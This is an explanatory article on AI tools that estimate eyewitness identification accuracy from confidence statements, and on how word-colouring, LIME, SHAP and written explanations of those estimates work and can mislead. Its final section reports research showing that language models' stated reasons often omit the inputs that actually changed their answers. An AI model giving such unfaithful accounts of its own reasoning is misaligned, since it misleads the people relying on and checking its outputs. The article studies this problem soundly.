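# What explanations of an AI's accuracy predictions let investigators and jurors check

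## What the AI estimates, and four things a person might check

Psychologists and legal scholars have begun to build artificial intelligence (AI) tools that read what an eyewitness says after picking someone out of a police lineup and estimate how likely the witness is to be right. *How AI tools can help assess verbal eyewitness statements* (2024) describes one of them, a language model that researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Quattrone Center trained to read such statements. Some tools also show a reason for the estimate so that a detective or juror can check it, but it is less obvious than it seems what the reason lets them check.

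Suppose a witness to a robbery looks at six photographs, picks one man and tells the officer, "I'm certain. I remember his eyes." The officer types these words into an AI tool, which estimates that the identification is 75% likely to be correct. Below that figure, "certain" appears in green because it raised the estimate, and "eyes" appears in orange because it lowered it. The case is invented, but the line about the eyes comes from University of Colorado Boulder's *How AI can enhance the accuracy of eyewitness identification* (2024). The 75% is an accuracy prediction, and the coloured words are an explanation of it.

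### Lineups and what witnesses say

A lineup tests a witness's memory. Police put one suspect among several people they know are innocent, called fillers, and ask the witness whether the culprit is there. American police mostly use sets of six photographs, one of the suspect and five of fillers, according to the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025), a chapter in a manual for judges. Live lineups have become less common, partly because it is hard to find live fillers who fit the description. "Lineup" here covers both photo and live lineups.

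The fillers stop a witness from finding the suspect by guesswork, but only if they fit the description the witness gave. If the witness picks a filler, the police know at once that the choice is wrong. They can't tell from the procedure whether a witness who picks the suspect is right, and the AI tools are meant to predict this.

After the witness chooses, the officer asks how sure they are. The answer, in the witness's own words, is the confidence statement. In 2014 a panel of the National Research Council recommended that police document these statements and film the whole procedure. The case of Uriah Courtney, which the National Academies recount, shows why. A man assaulted a 16-year-old student. When police first showed her an array of photographs, she called Courtney's "most similar", said she was "not sure" and put her confidence at 60%. At the trial she said she was sure and would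 never forget him. Courtney received a life sentence and served eight years before DNA from the victim's clothing excluded him and led to a man who lived near the scene.

Her memory had not improved between the two statements, but the wording a tool would have analyzed was very different.

The lineup was also poor. Both witnesses had described a man with a goatee, but only two of the five fillers had any facial hair, and Courtney's goatee was the most conspicuous. The officer who ran the procedure knew which man was the suspect and could have given it away without meaning to. Some states now have laws against lineups like this one. According to the Innocence Project's *The Breakthrough Policy Wins We Secured That Shaped 2025*, Indiana's 2025 law requires that fillers resemble the witness's description and that the suspect not noticeably stand out from them.

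### How often misidentification figures in wrongful convictions

An exoneration is the official clearing of a convicted person. The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 147 in the United States for 2024. In 38 of them (26%), a witness's mistaken identification contributed to the conviction. In one of those 38 cases, a California court had sentenced Charlotte Pleytez to 50 years to life for a murder. She went free after evidence emerged of who had committed it. The Registry recorded 3,646 exonerations from 1989 through 2024.

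*April 14* (Levy, 2026) quotes at length from the Registry's next report, which gives 97 exonerations for 2025, the lowest figure in any of its annual reports since 2013. That number will rise as the Registry learns of more cases, just as the total for 2024 has grown from 147 to 158.

Misidentification plays a part in a much higher share of DNA exonerations. The Innocence Project's *DNA Exonerations in the United States* covers the 375 such cases from 1989 to 2020, and misidentification played a part in 69% of them. Of the misidentification cases, 52% involved a photo array and 34% an in-person lineup, and these groups overlap because most of the cases involved more than one procedure. Petro and Petro attribute the gap between DNA exonerations and exonerations in general to differences in which crimes are most common in each collection and in how causes are classified.

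These percentages describe convictions that were later overturned. They leave out the many correct identifications, so they are not error rates for witnesses. Nobody knows how many identifications American police collect in a year, although the National Academies cite an estimate of tens of thousands of cases. The known errors did serious harm, and not only to the people imprisoned. Investigators eventually identified 165 of the actual assailants in the DNA cases. While innocent people served their sentences, those assailants committed further violent crimes that led to 154 convictions, 36 of them for murder.

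### Why judging a witness is hard

In *Eyewitness suspect identification*, Lindsay, Wixted and colleagues (2025) describe an emerging consensus that the link between a witness's confidence and accuracy varies predictably, depending on how police came to suspect the person, how they designed and ran the test, and when they asked the witness about confidence. They add that not all of their claims are firmly established. This consensus is less bleak than the prevailing expert view of a few decades ago. Most people take a confident witness to be reliable, but experts then considered confidence nearly worthless as a guide, on the grounds that confident identifications are only slightly more likely to be right than hesitant ones.

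John Wixted, one of the group, told BBC Science Focus, in *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted*, that early identifications are "pretty reliable", though not infallible. Elizabeth Loftus, whose research laid the groundwork for the study of memory contamination, replied that he overstates how accurate memory is. Even if Wixted is right, someone who has only the words "I'm certain" is poorly placed to judge an identification, because they don't know how good the lineup was or what an officer may have said beforehand.

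People tend to believe a confident witness less when the witness cites a visible feature, such as the eyes, than when the witness just says "I recognize him". Psychologists call this the featural justification effect, and a later section covers the experiments on it. So a listener can err by discounting a witness because of wording, as well as by trusting confidence too much. David Dobolyi, who works on information analytics at the University of Colorado Boulder and co-wrote one of those experiments, says the worst mistakes come from witnesses who are highly confident and wrong.

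*Using Artificial Intelligence to Assess Eyewitness Identification Accuracy* (Smith, Ayala and Ying, 2024) proposes using AI as an outside evaluator of the accuracy of eyewitness identifications.

### The investigator and the juror

Two kinds of people might use such an estimate, and they are in very different positions.

An investigator sees the 75% while the case is still open and can treat it as a lead. There may be camera footage to collect, an alibi to check, or DNA on something the robber touched. The investigator can also test the tool by deleting the sentence about the eyes and running the statement again to see whether the figure changes.

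Once a witness has studied the suspect's face in a police photograph, a second lineup tests memory of the photograph as much as memory of the robbery. For this reason, Wixted argues that the first test, which is the least contaminated, should be the main identification evidence in court. A second witness helps less than one might expect if that witness views the same flawed lineup. Both witnesses picked Courtney, for example. In 32% of the misidentification cases on the Innocence Project's list, more than one witness wrongly identified the same person.

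A juror would see the figure months or years later, and only if the judge admitted it under the rules of evidence. By then the witness may sound far surer than on the day of the lineup. The juror sees what the prosecution and the defence choose to present, and so for most purposes can only judge how well other people have checked the figure. Ordinarily a juror cannot visit the scene, look anything up or type a different sentence into the tool, and learns what deleting "eyes" does only if one of the parties has tried it and shows the result in court.

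The investigator and the juror see the same coloured words. The investigator can get an idea of what to do next from them, but the juror can only decide how much weight to give them.

### Four checks

"Checking the AI" can mean at least four things. In the robbery case they come to these questions:

1. Faithfulness: did the model, the part of the tool that turns words into a number, really use "certain" and "eyes" in the way the colours indicate?
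2. Cue validity: do witnesses who say such things in fact tend to be right, or wrong, as the model assumes?
3. Tool accuracy: over many identifications of this kind, how well do the tool's predictions match the truth?
4. The individual identification: is the man in the photograph the robber?

It is easy to slide from one of these to the next, and a yes to one does not supply a yes to another.

Suppose the colours are faithful. The officer removes the sentence about the eyes, the estimate goes up, and further tests of the model agree. The officer has learned that the sentence lowered the model's estimate, but not whether witnesses who mention eyes are mistaken more often. Perhaps they are, or perhaps the model picked up a quirk of the statements on which its developers trained it, or a prejudice of the people who labelled them. A faithful explanation of a bad reason is still useful because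 it reveals the reason, but the colours don't show that the reason is bad. To find that out, researchers have to compare many witnesses who mentioned eyes with many who did not, in cases where the researchers know whether the person identified was the culprit.

Even if certainty is associated with correct identifications and mentions of eyes are weakly associated with errors, the 75% may still be badly off. The model could give these cues the wrong weights, miss a stronger signal elsewhere in the statement, or be used on lineups unlike the ones it learned from. Suppose the robber had a goatee and only one man in the array has a noticeable one. A witness can then say "I'm certain" in good faith and be right far less often than a witness who says the same words after a fair lineup, but a tool that reads only the words will return 75% for both.

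Suppose researchers have tested the tool on many suitable cases and found that about three quarters of the identifications scored at 75% were correct. The score is then as accurate as anyone could ask. But about 25 of every 100 such identifications are still wrong, and the test results can't show whether the identification of the man in the photograph is one of them.

The National Academies' guide makes the same distinction. Science can in principle estimate how accurate testimony would be under known conditions, but the guide discourages experts from estimating the probability that a specific witness is accurate, because that judgment is the court's job and too many unknown variables affect any one case. The guide has human experts in mind. But a screen that shows "75% likely to be correct" beside one witness's words invites people to read the figure as an estimate about that witness, even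 if the tool's developers meant it to describe a group.

Some of those unknowns would never show up in a witness's words. Levy (2026), in *April 29; National Registry*, reproduces the Registry's account of Sherman Townsend, whom a Minnesota court convicted of burglary in 1998. A man from the neighbourhood told police he had seen the burglar run away and had no doubt it was Townsend. Years later, in prison, the man admitted to Townsend that he had committed the burglary himself and had named Townsend to confuse the police. There was no lineup in the Registry's account, and the National Academies say that eyewitnesses rarely lie. But a tool that treats expressions of certainty as a sign of good memory has no way to tell when a witness is lying.

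Learning whether one identification is right also reveals little about whether the tool is accurate. If camera footage puts the suspect in another town at the time of the robbery, the identification is wrong, but the tool may still be perfectly good, since a quarter of the identifications it scores at 75% should be wrong. If DNA ties him to the robbery, the identification is right, but this is almost no evidence that the tool is accurate, because a coin toss would have had an even chance of giving the same answer. The colours can misdescribe how an accurate tool works, or describe exactly how a useless one does.

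### Dobolyi's two demands

In November 2024, when the University of Colorado Boulder published an article about the experiment Dobolyi had run with three colleagues, he warned against blind trust in AI. He said people should understand why an AI makes a recommendation, especially when the stakes are as high as they are in eyewitness testimony. He also wanted tools that lead to better and less biased decisions, but only "if we can confirm their accuracy".

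Understanding and confirmed accuracy are separate demands, though both can sound like a request for trustworthy AI, and a tool could meet one without the other. The green and orange words provide some of the understanding he asks for, if they are faithful, and they let an investigator question the cues. They don't show how often the tool has been right. A program that hid its workings and showed only "75%" could meet the demand for confirmed accuracy if independent researchers had tested it on thousands of lineups and published the results, but its users still wouldn't know why it gave that figure for this witness.

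The demands also require different evidence from different people. An explanation can appear on screen with every prediction, for anyone to read. But confirming accuracy requires a large set of identifications for which the culprit is independently known, and neither a detective with one open case nor a juror with one defendant has such a set.

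## How a witness's words become a predicted accuracy

Police seldom have independent proof of who committed a crime, so psychologists test witnesses with staged crimes. A volunteer watches a short video of a robbery, looks at a lineup and says whether the culprit is in it. The researchers chose the culprit, so they know whether each answer is correct. AI tools learn from examples collected in these experiments, and researchers can also use the experiments to test the tools.

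Fitzgerald, Rubínová and colleagues assembled crime videos and mugshots of 231 people for *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database* (2025). Their 1,584 participants each watched six videos and viewed a lineup after each one. When the lineup included the culprit, participants picked the right face 59.0% of the time on average.

Researchers usually leave the culprit out of some lineups, because police sometimes suspect the wrong person. Often no one in these lineups is designated as the innocent suspect, so researchers estimate how many witnesses would have picked that person by dividing the number of picks by the number of faces. If 60 witnesses pick someone from a six-person lineup without the culprit, the estimate is that about ten would have picked the innocent suspect. According to *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, high-confidence identifications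 of suspects in one laboratory study were about 97% correct by this method, and the estimate for real lineups run by Houston police was similar. The Houston figure comes from a statistical model, since no one knew for certain which suspects were guilty, and both figures assume that half of all lineups contain the culprit.

After choosing, participants say in their own words how sure they are. Pennekamp, Mansour and Batstone (2024), in *Variability in verbal eyewitness confidence*, collected statements about 1,099 identifications and found 781 different wordings, which they reduced to 132 distinct statements.

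### From words to a percentage

A statistical model works on numbers, so the developers first have to convert the witness's words into numbers. The simplest method is to count how often each word on a list appears in the statement. If the witness said "certain" once and never said "think", the row of numbers for that statement has a 1 under "certain" and a 0 under "think". Computer scientists call this a "bag of words" because it ignores word order.

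The model then gives each word a weight, positive if the word goes with correct identifications and negative if it goes with mistaken ones. To score a statement, it adds the words' weights to a baseline and converts the total to a probability. The table shows how one such model, a logistic regression with invented weights, would reach 75% for the robbery witness who said, "I'm certain. I remember his eyes." Words missing from the table have a weight of zero.

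| Part of the statement | Weight | Running total | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.2 | 0.2 | 55% |
| "certain" | +1.1 | 1.3 | 79% |
| "remember" | +0.1 | 1.4 | 80% |
| "eyes" | −0.3 | 1.1 | 75% |

The total, 1.1, is the natural logarithm of the odds that the identification is correct. The odds are therefore e^1.1, or about 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%. In one step:

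probability = 1 / (1 + e^−1.1) ≈ 0.75

If the officer deletes "I remember his eyes", the words "remember" and "eyes" no longer count, so the total rises to 1.3 and the prediction to 79%.

A weight's effect in percentage points depends on the total from the witness's other words. Here "eyes", with a weight of −0.3, lowers the prediction by about five points. For a witness whose other words brought the total to 3.0, the same weight would lower it from 95% to 94%. This matters for the charts that developers draw from such weights, which the next section discusses.

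The software calculates the weights from the staged crimes. It starts with arbitrary weights, predicts the accuracy of every identification in the training data, compares the predictions with the ground truth and adjusts the weights to improve the match. A standard way to score the match is to take the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If the model predicts a 75% chance that the witness is right, the score is ln 0.75, or −0.29, when the witness is right and ln 0.25, or −1.39, when the witness is wrong. Scores closer to zero are better, so the software searches for the weights that bring the total closest to zero.

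"Certain" gets a positive weight if, among otherwise similar statements, it appears more often with correct identifications than with mistaken ones. The weight reflects this pattern in those experiments but doesn't explain it. The baseline also depends on the share of correct identifications in the training data, which is one reason a tool can fail when conditions change.

Counting words can misread negation. A witness who says "I'm not certain. I remember his eyes" also gets 75% from the invented model, because "not" has no weight. Giving "not" a negative weight would correct that prediction, but it would wrongly lower the predicted accuracy of a witness who says "I do not have any doubt".

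### Discrimination and calibration

Researchers can judge a model's percentages in two ways, and a tool can do well on one and badly on the other.

Discrimination is how well the tool scores correct identifications above mistaken ones. Suppose it scores three correct identifications at 90%, 80% and 60%, and two mistaken ones at 70% and 40%. Pairing each correct identification with each mistaken one gives six pairs, and the correct one scores higher in five of them. In the sixth, the correct one scores 60% and the mistaken one 70%. Discrimination on this measure is therefore 5/6, or 83%. Random scores would get about 50%.

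Calibration is how closely the tool's percentages match the share of identifications that are correct. If a well-calibrated tool gives each of 100 identifications a score of 80%, about 80 of them should be correct.

If 60% of a set of identifications are correct and a tool gives every one of them 60%, the tool is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate correct identifications from incorrect ones. If a well-calibrated tool's scores were all halved, they would be too low, but their order would stay the same, and so would the tool's discrimination. A detective deciding which of two cases needs more work mostly needs discrimination. Anyone who reads "75%" as a three-in-four chance is relying on calibration.

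### What the words add

Asking witnesses for a number would be simpler than using software to interpret their words, and it would provide the same information if "I'm certain" only means "95%".

Seale-Carlisle, Grabman and Dodson (2022), in *The language of accurate and inaccurate eyewitnesses*, tested this by training a model to tell the statements of correct witnesses from those of mistaken ones. The words helped predict accuracy even when the researchers already knew how confident the witness was, as a number, and how long the witness took to choose. Greenspan, Lyman and Heaton (2024), in *Assessing Verbal Eyewitness Confidence Statements Using Natural Language Processing*, describe it as a basic model that only counted words. They add that the statements included witnesses' reasons as well as their confidence, and that police don't usually collect reasons. Some of the benefit may therefore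 be lost if an officer asks only "How sure are you?"

The benefit also depended on how well the witness recognizes faces. The words of strong recognizers distinguished correct from mistaken identifications better than the words of weak recognizers did. *Understanding Verbal Confidence Statements* (Grabman, 2022), a dissertation by one of the three researchers, reports the same pattern. A tool that uses only a witness's words gives both kinds of witness the same score for the same statement, though the score is less informative for a weak recognizer. Police could give witnesses a face-recognition test, but that would add a step to the procedure and another input to validate.

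The same group later checked whether numeric ratings had looked weak only because the scales were too coarse. *A comparison between numeric confidence ratings and verbal confidence statements* (Seale-Carlisle, Grabman and colleagues, 2024) tested rating scales with 3, 6, 21 and 101 points. Finer scales predicted accuracy better, but several machine-learning algorithms still extracted information from the witnesses' words that the ratings lacked. The researchers recommend that police collect both ratings and verbal statements.

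*Beyond the confidence-accuracy relation* (Ayala, Smith and Wells, 2025) combined witnesses' confidence, their decision time and the language they used to justify their choices. Each helped to separate accurate from inaccurate decisions, and all three together did best. The language model also seemed to have learned a distinction that psychologists already knew. Accurate witnesses tended to use absolute language, matching one face to memory ("that's him"), while inaccurate ones tended to use relative language, comparing the faces with each other ("he looks the most like him"). The student who first called Uriah Courtney "most similar" was using relative language. This distinction is more reassuring than a long list of weighted words because there is a reason to expect it to hold in other lineups, since a witness who picks the closest match will pick somebody even when the culprit is absent.

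*Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship* reports an experiment on the two older cues, in which confidence predicted the accuracy of identifications better than response time did. The best sign of accuracy was a fast choice made with high confidence. Response time did not help predict accuracy when witnesses rejected the lineup, whereas Ayala's team found that it helped with rejections too.

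In a June 2026 dissertation, *A Machine Learning Investigation of Numeric and Verbal Metamemory Judgments*, Gettleman separated statements of certainty ("I'm certain") from justifications ("I remember his eyes"). In an ordinary memory task, most of the extra information was in the justifications. In the eyewitness task, it depended on how the justification and the statement of certainty combined. The invented model above can't represent such combinations, because it subtracts 0.3 for "eyes" whatever else the witness says. A model could have a separate weight for "certain" and "eyes" together, but hundreds of words form tens of thousands of pairs, and most would appear too rarely in the data to estimate a reliable weight.

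Gettleman also studied identifications of people of another race, which are less accurate on average. Confidence still helped predict which were correct.

### Estimating what the witness meant

Greenspan and her colleagues built a tool that also takes a typed confidence statement and returns percentages. But they trained it to predict how confident the witness was, using no data on whether the witness was right.

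An officer who hears "fairly certain" has to guess what the witness means, and people guess differently. *Interpreting eyewitness confidence* reports that when people convert such statements into numbers, they don't always give even "completely certain" the top number, and they disagree most about statements of low confidence.

The training data came from three experiments in which participants stated their confidence in words and then as a number. The number determined whether the words were labelled low (0–25%), medium (26–74%) or high (75–100%) confidence. Greenspan and colleagues started with RoBERTa, a language model that had learned English by guessing hidden words in Wikipedia and a large collection of web pages, and trained it further to sort statements into these three classes. RoBERTa takes account of how words affect each other, so it can learn that "not very" signals low confidence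 even though "very" usually strengthens a claim. The researchers also wrote 115 training statements containing numbers to teach it to classify phrases such as "100% sure".

They then tested the model on 4,541 identifications from four other experiments. The class it chose matched the witness's own number 71% of the time, and 83% of the time when it only had to distinguish high confidence from anything lower. A perfect score was impossible because one witness may use "pretty confident" to mean 80% and another may use it to mean 60%. In the largest of the four experiments, these differences limited the best possible score to 85%, and the model scored 73%. A second language model with about ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did no better, which suggests that a bigger model alone won't close the gap.

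The researchers also ran the tool on 35 phrases from real witnesses in Sacramento. It distinguished the phrases that human coders had sorted into different classes, so it seems to cope with the way real witnesses talk. But the test checked only whether the tool agreed with the coders, without considering whether the witnesses were right.

Law360's *Law Center Creates AI Tool For Assessing Witness Confidence* gives the tool's output for "I am confident that is the person" as 92% highly confident, 8% somewhat confident and 0% not confident. The 92% is the probability that the witness would put their own confidence at 75% or more, not the probability that they picked the culprit. If the robbery witness would have said "95%" and the tool classifies their confidence as high, the tool is correct even if the man in the photograph is innocent.

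The confidence class has some connection with accuracy, because confident witnesses are right more often. In one of the better scenarios in *How AI tools can help assess verbal eyewitness statements*, witnesses whose statements the model classed as high confidence were correct nearly 90% of the time, against about 50% for low confidence. But in two of the four experiments, witnesses who gave high numbers were only about 13 percentage points more likely to be right than the others, and accuracy did not differ measurably between low and medium confidence. "High" therefore has no fixed accuracy, and a detective would need to know which experiment the case most resembles.

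A bigger problem with reading the 90% as the chance that a suspect is guilty is that the researchers analyzed only lineups that contained the culprit. Every mistaken witness in their data therefore picked a known filler. None picked an innocent suspect from a lineup without the culprit, which is the error that sends innocent people to prison. Witnesses may well use similar words when they make either mistake, since they don't know whether the face they picked belongs to a filler or a suspect. But the percentages still can't be used as chances of guilt, because they depend on how often lineups contain the culprit.

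The tool has one more output. It gives a probability for each of the three classes, and Greenspan and colleagues use the spread of these probabilities to measure how vague a statement is. They call the measure confidence entropy, after a quantity in information theory:

entropy = −[p(low) log₂ p(low) + p(medium) log₂ p(medium) + p(high) log₂ p(high)]

If the model puts all the probability on one class, the entropy is 0. If it gives each class one third, the entropy is 1.58, the maximum. The statement in the Law360 example comes out at about 0.40. One participant wrote, "I am completely, 100% confident", after saying it was him for sure, and scored 0.10. At the other end, a rambling answer that began "I don't recognize any of them" and ended by allowing that the culprit might be there got 20% high, 42% medium and 37% low, for an entropy of 1.52. (It reads more like a rejection of the lineup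 than an identification.)

Among highly confident witnesses, the vaguer ones were wrong more often. The researchers propose entropy as a new sign of accuracy, but their results give it modest support. They tested whether entropy helped predict accuracy once they knew the exact number each witness had given. In one experiment it had a tiny effect that was just statistically significant (p = .049), and in the other they detected none (p = .519). Entropy may be most useful when police have only a witness's words, as they usually do.

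### Three uses, and no sign of police adoption

Smith and colleagues propose using AI as an outside evaluator that judges identifications independently. They also suggest two other uses. AI could advise a human evaluator, either by clarifying what a witness said or by estimating how likely the witness is to be right. Or researchers could work out how a successful AI separates accurate from inaccurate identifications, then teach investigators to do the same.

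The tool for classifying confidence fits the adviser's role because it clarifies what a witness said. It would make a poor evaluator because it has no data on which witnesses were right. A model trained on correct and mistaken identifications could fill either role, but as an evaluator its errors would enter the result without a person reviewing them. Smith and colleagues expect transparency and interpretability to be key to how AI affects the legal system. They are indispensable for training people, because nobody can imitate the calculations of a model like RoBERTa, which has 125 million parameters. An investigator could, however, learn the pattern Ayala's team found, that accurate witnesses are confident and fast and use absolute language.

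It is unclear whether a short lesson would help. *The confidence-accuracy relationship for lineup decisions holds for the Dutch identification procedure* includes a small trial without AI, in which the people running the lineups had a 15-minute briefing on decision time, absolute and relative judgments, and similar cues. The correlation between their confidence in witnesses who picked someone and whether those witnesses were right was .25 before the briefing and .32 after it (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). There were only 23 such witnesses before the briefing and 32 after, so the improvement could easily be chance.

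No police force appears to be using any of these tools on real cases. Paul Heaton, who helped build the confidence classifier, told Law360 that police and attorneys could use it, and anyone can run it free online, but the article names no department that does. In November 2024, Kelso wrote in *Can AI-Assistance Improve Evaluations of Eyewitness Lineup Identifications?* that no tool exists to help police tell reliable eyewitnesses from unreliable ones. The classifier was already online by then, so this is true only of tools that predict accuracy directly. Kelso and three colleagues, quoted in Palo Alto University's *AI and Eyewitness Testimony*, say they are not arguing for immediate adoption by police. Their predictions come from laboratory experiments, and they want more evidence that the predictions hold for real lineups.

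## How an explanation is made and what it shows

The green and orange words come from a second calculation, which a program runs after the model has made its prediction. In the simplest version, the program deletes one word from the statement, runs the model again and records how far the prediction moves. The robbery witness said, "I'm certain. I remember his eyes," and the invented model gave 75%. Deleting one word at a time gives these results:

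| Word deleted | New prediction | Effect of the word |
|---|---|---|
| "certain" | 50% | +25 points |
| "remember" | 73% | +2 points |
| "eyes" | 80% | −5 points |

The program colours "certain" green because it added 25 points, and "eyes" orange because it took away five. "Remember" gets a pale green, or no colour if the developer decided to ignore effects this small. A bar chart shows the same numbers as bars to the right and left of a line.

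The developer also chooses the scale for the shading. If the software gives the strongest word in every statement the darkest shade, a word that added 3 points for one witness will look the same as a word that added 25 for another.

The colours don't show the largest part of the prediction. With all three words deleted, the model still predicts its baseline of 55%. The words account for only 20 of the 75 percentage points, and someone looking at a coloured statement has no reason to think about the other 55.

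Deleting words one at a time can also miss cues that overlap. Suppose another model adds 1.1 to its total if the witness says "certain" or "positive", but nothing extra for saying both. When a witness says both, deleting either word leaves the total unchanged, so neither gets a colour even though the model relied on them.

In a model with three weights and a baseline, anyone can find the influential words by reading the weights, but an investigator would learn nothing from reading the parameters of a language model like RoBERTa. Researchers therefore feed such a model altered inputs and look only at its predictions. LIME and SHAP are the two standard ways of doing this.

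### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME is local because it explains one prediction at a time, and model-agnostic because it works on any model that turns inputs into predictions.

LIME makes many copies of a witness's statement, each with random words missing, and runs the model on every copy. It then gives each word a fixed number of points, chosen so that a starting value plus the points for the words left in a copy comes as close as possible to the model's prediction for that copy. Copies that keep most of the original words count for more in this fit. Each word's points determine its colour.

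Only three words affect the invented model's prediction, so there are eight versions to consider. Adding "certain" raises the prediction by 23 to 26 points, depending on which of the other two words are present. If all eight versions are weighted equally, the best-fitting sum gives "certain" 24 points, "remember" 2 and "eyes" −6. Giving more weight to the versions closest to the original moves these figures slightly towards the 25 and −5 in the table above.

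In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimizes

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

Here f is the model that LIME is explaining, z is one of the altered copies, and the sum runs over all the copies. The term in square brackets is the gap between the model's prediction and the prediction from the simple sum. The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to e^(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

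Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For text, it limits the explanation to a set number of words. If the limit is six, at most six words of a long statement will be coloured, and the rest will look irrelevant even if they affected the prediction.

LIME can also fail because no simple sum fits the model. If the model reacts to combinations of words even in statements very close to the original, any set of points will misdescribe it. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring how well the sum fits and showing the result to the user. An eyewitness tool would then show a second number, and a detective would have to understand that it describes the quality of the chart, not the witness.

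### Shapley values

The other method borrows from cooperative game theory, where economists wanted a fair way to divide revenue that players had earned together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied the idea to predictions and called the result SHAP. It treats the words as players and divides the prediction among them as if it were revenue.

The method matters most when words interact. Suppose a new model starts from a baseline of 0.2, adds 1.1 for "certain" and nothing for "eyes", but subtracts 0.6 when a witness uses both words.

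| Words in the statement | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 55% |
| "eyes" only | 0.2 | 55% |
| "certain" only | 1.3 | 79% |
| Both | 0.7 | 67% |

A word's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the total when the words are added one at a time, starting with neither, in every possible order. "Certain" raises the total by 1.1 if it is added first but by only 0.5 if it is added after "eyes", so its average is +0.8. "Eyes" changes nothing if it is added first and lowers the total by 0.6 if it is added after "certain", so its average is −0.3.

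Deleting one word at a time gives different scores. Deleting "certain" lowers the total from 0.7 to 0.2, so "certain" gets +0.5. Deleting "eyes" raises it from 0.7 to 1.3, so "eyes" gets −0.6.

| Method | "certain" | "eyes" |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | +0.8 | −0.3 |
| Deleting one word at a time | +0.5 | −0.6 |

In the chart of Shapley values, the bar for "certain" is more than twice as long as the bar for "eyes". In the other chart, "eyes" has the longer bar, so a juror could reasonably conclude that the witness's remark about the eyes mattered more to the model than the witness's certainty. Both charts describe the same model and the same statement, and neither contains an arithmetic error.

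For any number of words, n, the Shapley value of word i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

S is a set of the other words, |S| is the number of words in it, and the sum covers every such set, including the empty one. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. The second is the change in the model's output when word i is added to S. With two words, each share is one half, so the example above needed only simple averages.

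Lundberg and Lee's main argument for Shapley values is a proof that only Shapley values have all three properties they think an explanation of this kind should have. The points must add up to the prediction, a missing word must get no points, and if the model changes so that a word contributes more, the word's points must not go down. In the example, +0.8 and −0.3 add up to 0.5, the difference between the total with both words (0.7) and with neither (0.2). The results of deleting one word at a time add up to −0.1, which has no similar interpretation.

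The proof doesn't make Shapley values the right choice for every purpose. An officer who wants to know what the tool would have predicted if the witness had never mentioned the eyes needs the figure for deleting "eyes", which is 0.6, twice the Shapley value.

LIME falls between the two. If it fits its simple sum to the four totals above and weights them equally, it returns the Shapley values. The more weight it gives to versions close to the original, the closer its values get to +0.5 and −0.6. Lundberg and Lee note that LIME's users choose these weights by rule of thumb. They worked out which weights always produce Shapley values, and LIME with those weights is called Kernel SHAP.

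The choice of units also affects the chart. The figures above are in the model's internal totals. In percentage points, deleting one word at a time gives "certain" +12 and "eyes" −12, so their bars are the same length, while the Shapley values are +18 for "certain" and −6 for "eyes".

SHAP values also depend on what the developer puts in place of a missing word. SHAP usually compares the statement with a set of background statements. For a model that adds up word weights, and with the words treated as independent, Lundberg and Lee show that a word's value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its presence in this statement (1 or 0) and its average presence in the background statements. If "certain" has a weight of 1.1 and appears in 30% of the background statements, it gets 1.1 × 0.7, or 0.77, in a statement that contains it. If "think" has a weight of −0.8 and appears in 25%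 of them, a witness who never says "think" gets +0.2 for leaving it out. A bar chart can show that +0.2, but a statement with coloured words can't, because "think" isn't in the text.

These differences are common in practice. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on eight models and four datasets and found that they often disagreed. In its interviews, 84% of practitioners had encountered such disagreements in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve them. In court, each side could choose the method whose chart supports its case.

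### Reasons in sentences

A tool can also give its reasons in sentences, and they may come from a template, an expert or a language model.

A template is a sentence with gaps that the software fills using the same numbers a chart would show, such as "The word 'eyes' lowered this estimate by 5 points." *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes several forms of explanation that suit legal reasoning. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have led to a different result: "Without the word 'certain', the estimate would have been 50%." A semi-factual explanation names something that made no difference: "The estimate would have stayed above 70% even without the word 'remember'." The paper also describes LORE, a program that generates a rule for the case and further rules for how the result would change. Templates sound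 stilted, but they are as faithful as the numbers behind them, and an officer can test a counterfactual by typing in the changed statement.

An expert can write the reasons in advance. A psychologist might attach this sentence to every statement that compares the faces in the lineup: "Witnesses who pick the face that looks most like the culprit are more often mistaken." Ayala's team found such a pattern, so the reader learns something about cue validity that colour can't show. But the model may have given the statement a low score because of some other word, in which case the sentence misexplains the prediction even though the psychology is sound.

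Language models can write reasons for each case, and these are the most readable explanations. For the robbery witness, a language model might write, "The witness expressed strong certainty and recalled a specific detail, which suggests a clear memory." This is plausible but wrong about the invented model, in which the specific detail lowered the estimate.

How often this happens depends on how researchers define a faithful reason. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict definition. The researchers inserted a word or phrase into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. A faithful reason should mention the insertion if it changed the answer and leave it out if it didn't. One example asks why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If inserting "secretly" changes the answer from "to be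 helpful" to "to take credit", the reason should mention the secrecy.

The researchers measured the correlation between whether inserted words changed a model's answer and whether the model's stated reason mentioned them. For two fairly small language models, with about eight billion parameters each, the correlation started near zero, so whether a reason mentioned the words was almost no guide to whether they had affected the answer. After the researchers rewarded the models for faithful reasons, the correlation rose to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on types of question the models had not trained on. The improvement carried over poorly to other kinds of insertion. A model trained with random inserted words didn't reliably learn to report that a user's stated opinion had influenced its answer.

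A second result suggests that ordinary training may not fix this. Cheah and colleagues trained the models to predict which insertions would change their own answers, and the models became fairly good at it. But when the models were then asked to explain their answers, they still usually failed to mention those insertions.

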